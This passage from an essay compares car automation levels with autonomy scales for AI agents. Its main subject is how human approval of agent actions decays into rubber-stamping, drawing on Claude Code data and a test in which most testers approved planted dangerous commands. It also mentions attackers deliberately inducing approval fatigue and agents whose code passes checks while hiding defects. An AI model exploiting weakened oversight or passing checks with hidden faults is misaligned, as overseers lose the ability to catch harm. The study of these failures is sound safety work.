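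In Feng and colleagues' scale, the Level 4 approver is the closest match to a Level 3 driver. The agent works alone and contacts the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs permission for a consequential action. If the user approves everything without reading it, the agent behaves much like a Level 5 agent, which has no user to consult. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question, and note that an agent that needs one click to take a risky action may be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

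But their proposed test would not detect the problem. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first tries a set of tasks alone, and a standby user then gives more and more help until the agent reaches a target success rate. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed. This measures how much the agent depends on the user, but not whether a tired user at the end of a working day would give useful help. SAE's standard has the same gap, since it still counts a sleeping person as the fallback-ready user.

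Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make this criticism of role-based scales in general. The scales leave out the mental work of an approver, who has to judge each decision as an expert would, follow a plan with many steps and remember what the agent has already done. The paper also applies Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to people who oversee AI agents.

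### Do people read what they approve?

The best measurements come from people who use AI to write software. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too. The 39% rejection rate for plans Claude Code shows the same users is more informative. They evidently read some things, but plans arrive occasionally, while permission requests come by the dozen or the hundred each day.

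Anthropic also ran a direct test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved, and testers stopped six that it had allowed.

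The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own files. They also knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not for what. Anthropic was about to make the automated checker its default, and the result supported that decision. Still, a developer would have to be several times more careful than these testers to catch even half of the dangerous commands. The drop over a session also looks much like the loss of vigilance that Mackworth measured in 1950.

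Users also choose to review less. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports from an earlier Anthropic study that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. In the same study, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, about 9% of the time against 5%. So part of the change is that people supervise differently, intervening when something looks wrong instead of checking every step. Fridman's Tesla drivers may have done something similar.

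That approach works only if trouble is visible. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes passed the automatic checks despite a hidden defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects and remained confident, either because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault or because they found evidence of it and misread it. The sample is small, but the pattern resembles the Volvo test-track crashes.

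Real mishaps show the same pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had permission to act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it can authorise anything the script contains. These counts do not measure the overall risk, because reports of mishaps do not show how often careful review prevents one.

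Anthropic responded by automating most of the checking. Its automated checker has been the default for new sessions on several of its plans since August 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those approved manually and 2.4% of those checked automatically. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

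But if the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This is a kind of takeover request, and it comes when the agent is having trouble and the user may have been doing something else for hours.

### An agent can usually wait

A Level 3 car keeps moving while it waits for its driver, but an AI agent can stop until its user returns. Takeover time therefore hardly matters for most agent tasks, and experiments on how fast drivers reach the wheel are of little use to designers of AI agents. Research on whether people understand what they are looking at is more relevant.

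Developers already use this advantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that several major platforms have converged on agents that pause before a consequential action, present the facts to a person and resume only after an explicit decision. It also reports that this oversight is already weakening, because users who see too many requests stop reading them.

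Pausing helps only when the agent recognises that it should pause, just as a Level 3 car can ask for help with a closed lane only if it has detected the closure. Stopping can also do harm. An agent that halts halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable, and one responding to a cyberattack may have no time to wait. The safest designs limit agents to actions that somebody can undo, so it makes sense that the AAM/5C model uses rollback as the equivalent of a car's minimal risk condition.

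The two kinds of supervision also fail for opposite reasons, since a Level 3 driver gets too few requests to stay in practice and a developer gets so many that each one seems unimportant. Carmakers want fewer, earlier requests. Agent designers can group decisions into a single plan, and the 39% rejection rate suggests people engage with plans.

Overseers of AI agents face two dangers that drivers do not. Attackers may deliberately cause approval fatigue, as Google DeepMind research cited in the Singapore Consensus anticipates. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that developers may train future models on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, that training could reward agents for sounding confident.

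Employers can easily test the person overseeing an AI agent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and giving a break or more training to anyone who misses them. Nobody could safely stage emergencies on a motorway to check whether owners of Level 3 cars were ready to take over.

Liability rules for self-driving cars are harder to apply to AI agents. The European policy think tank interface draws on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act to suggest how lawmakers might divide responsibility for harm by AI agents. The Act can protect the "user-in-charge" because a car logs when its self-driving feature is on. But an agent's user may have set the goal, approved some steps without reading them and let the agent approve the rest, so it is harder to tell who was in control.

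### Levels that arrive out of order

Waymo opened its Level 4 taxis to the public before anyone could lease a Level 3 car, and AI agents have appeared in an even less orderly sequence. On Feng and colleagues' scale for agents, the Level 5 examples are Voyager, a 2023 research agent that plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that runs machine-learning research by itself. The Level 2 examples include Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in 2025.

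The reason is much the same as with robotaxis. A research team can let an agent run alone in a game or a sandbox, where mistakes do little harm. An agent that works alongside the public needs a good interface, ways to pass control back and forth, and protection against users' errors. Systems in the middle of the scale can therefore be less capable than those at the top, but they need more support around them.

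OpenAI's stages have a similar problem if read literally. Axios describes the fourth stage as AI that can "aid in invention", and AlphaFold was already helping scientists before ChatGPT made the first stage familiar. OpenAI may have meant only general systems, but then the definition needs to include that condition.

Users also decide how much freedom to give an AI agent without waiting for it to reach a level on a performance scale. In their 2024 revision, Morris and colleagues marked full autonomy as "not yet unlocked" and thought it would probably need AI that performs at the 99th percentile or better. Two years later, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. Those users could still interrupt the agent, so this was not quite full autonomy.

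### When did Level 3 arrive?

Suppose that at the start of 2017 two forecasters estimated the probability that Level 3 would arrive by the end of 2021. An optimist said 90% and a sceptic said 20%. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if Level 3 arrived by then and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

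| What counts as arrival | Event | By the end of 2021? | Optimist (90%) | Sceptic (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Audi presents the A8, July 2017 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| First lease | Honda Legend in Japan, March 2021 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| First sale | Mercedes-Benz in Germany, May 2022 | No | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| First US approval | Mercedes-Benz in Nevada, January 2023 | No | 0.81 | 0.04 |
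| Common use | Not yet, in December 2026 | No | 0.81 | 0.04 |

The optimist scores very well in the first two rows and poorly in the other three, although neither forecast changed. A third forecaster who said 50% would score 0.25 in every row. Someone who guessed 2020 would have been three years late on the announcement, one year early on the first lease, two years early on the first sale and three years early on US approval. That guess is already at least six years early on common use.

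Small changes in wording can also change whether the deadline was met. Germany approved Drive Pilot on 2 December 2021, four weeks before the deadline, but German customers could only order it less than five months after the deadline. The word "arrive" also doesn't specify whether the product has to stay available. Private buyers could get a Level 3 car in 2023, but by the end of 2026 no carmaker had one in production for them.

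AI scales leave the same choice open. One principle behind the DeepMind scale is to rate a system's potential rather than its deployment, because law, ethics or safety may hold back a capable system. On that principle, a demonstration of Audi's car in 2017 might have been enough to count as Level 3. Morris and colleagues accept that potential and practice can differ. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, since most people could not write the instructions that got the best results. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a study in which Anthropic found that users give its models less latitude than the models can handle. Forecasts of what AI can do and of what people let it do may therefore come true years apart.

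OpenAI's third stage has two published definitions. Axios describes agents as "systems that can take actions", while the Bloomberg story describes systems that can spend several days acting for a user. At the end of 2024, AI systems clearly met the first definition but almost certainly did not meet the second.

Forecasters can avoid much of this by describing the event instead of the level. They need to specify the place, the kind of customer, the minimum operating conditions, the number of users and the source they will use to decide the answer. A question about Level 3 might ask whether, by 31 December 2028, at least 10,000 private buyers in the United States will have taken delivery of a car that lets them look away from the road at 100 km/h but requires them to take over when asked. This question would still work if General Motors sold such a car without calling it Level 3, or if SAE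 changed its definitions.

It would also need a rule for missing data, since Mercedes-Benz never confirmed how many Drive Pilot cars it sold. The threshold of 10,000 is arbitrary, but it is far above the 114 American cars on the Mercedes-Benz update list and far below 1% of a year's new cars in the United States, or about 160,000. A forecaster can choose another number, as long as they do so before the cars go on sale.
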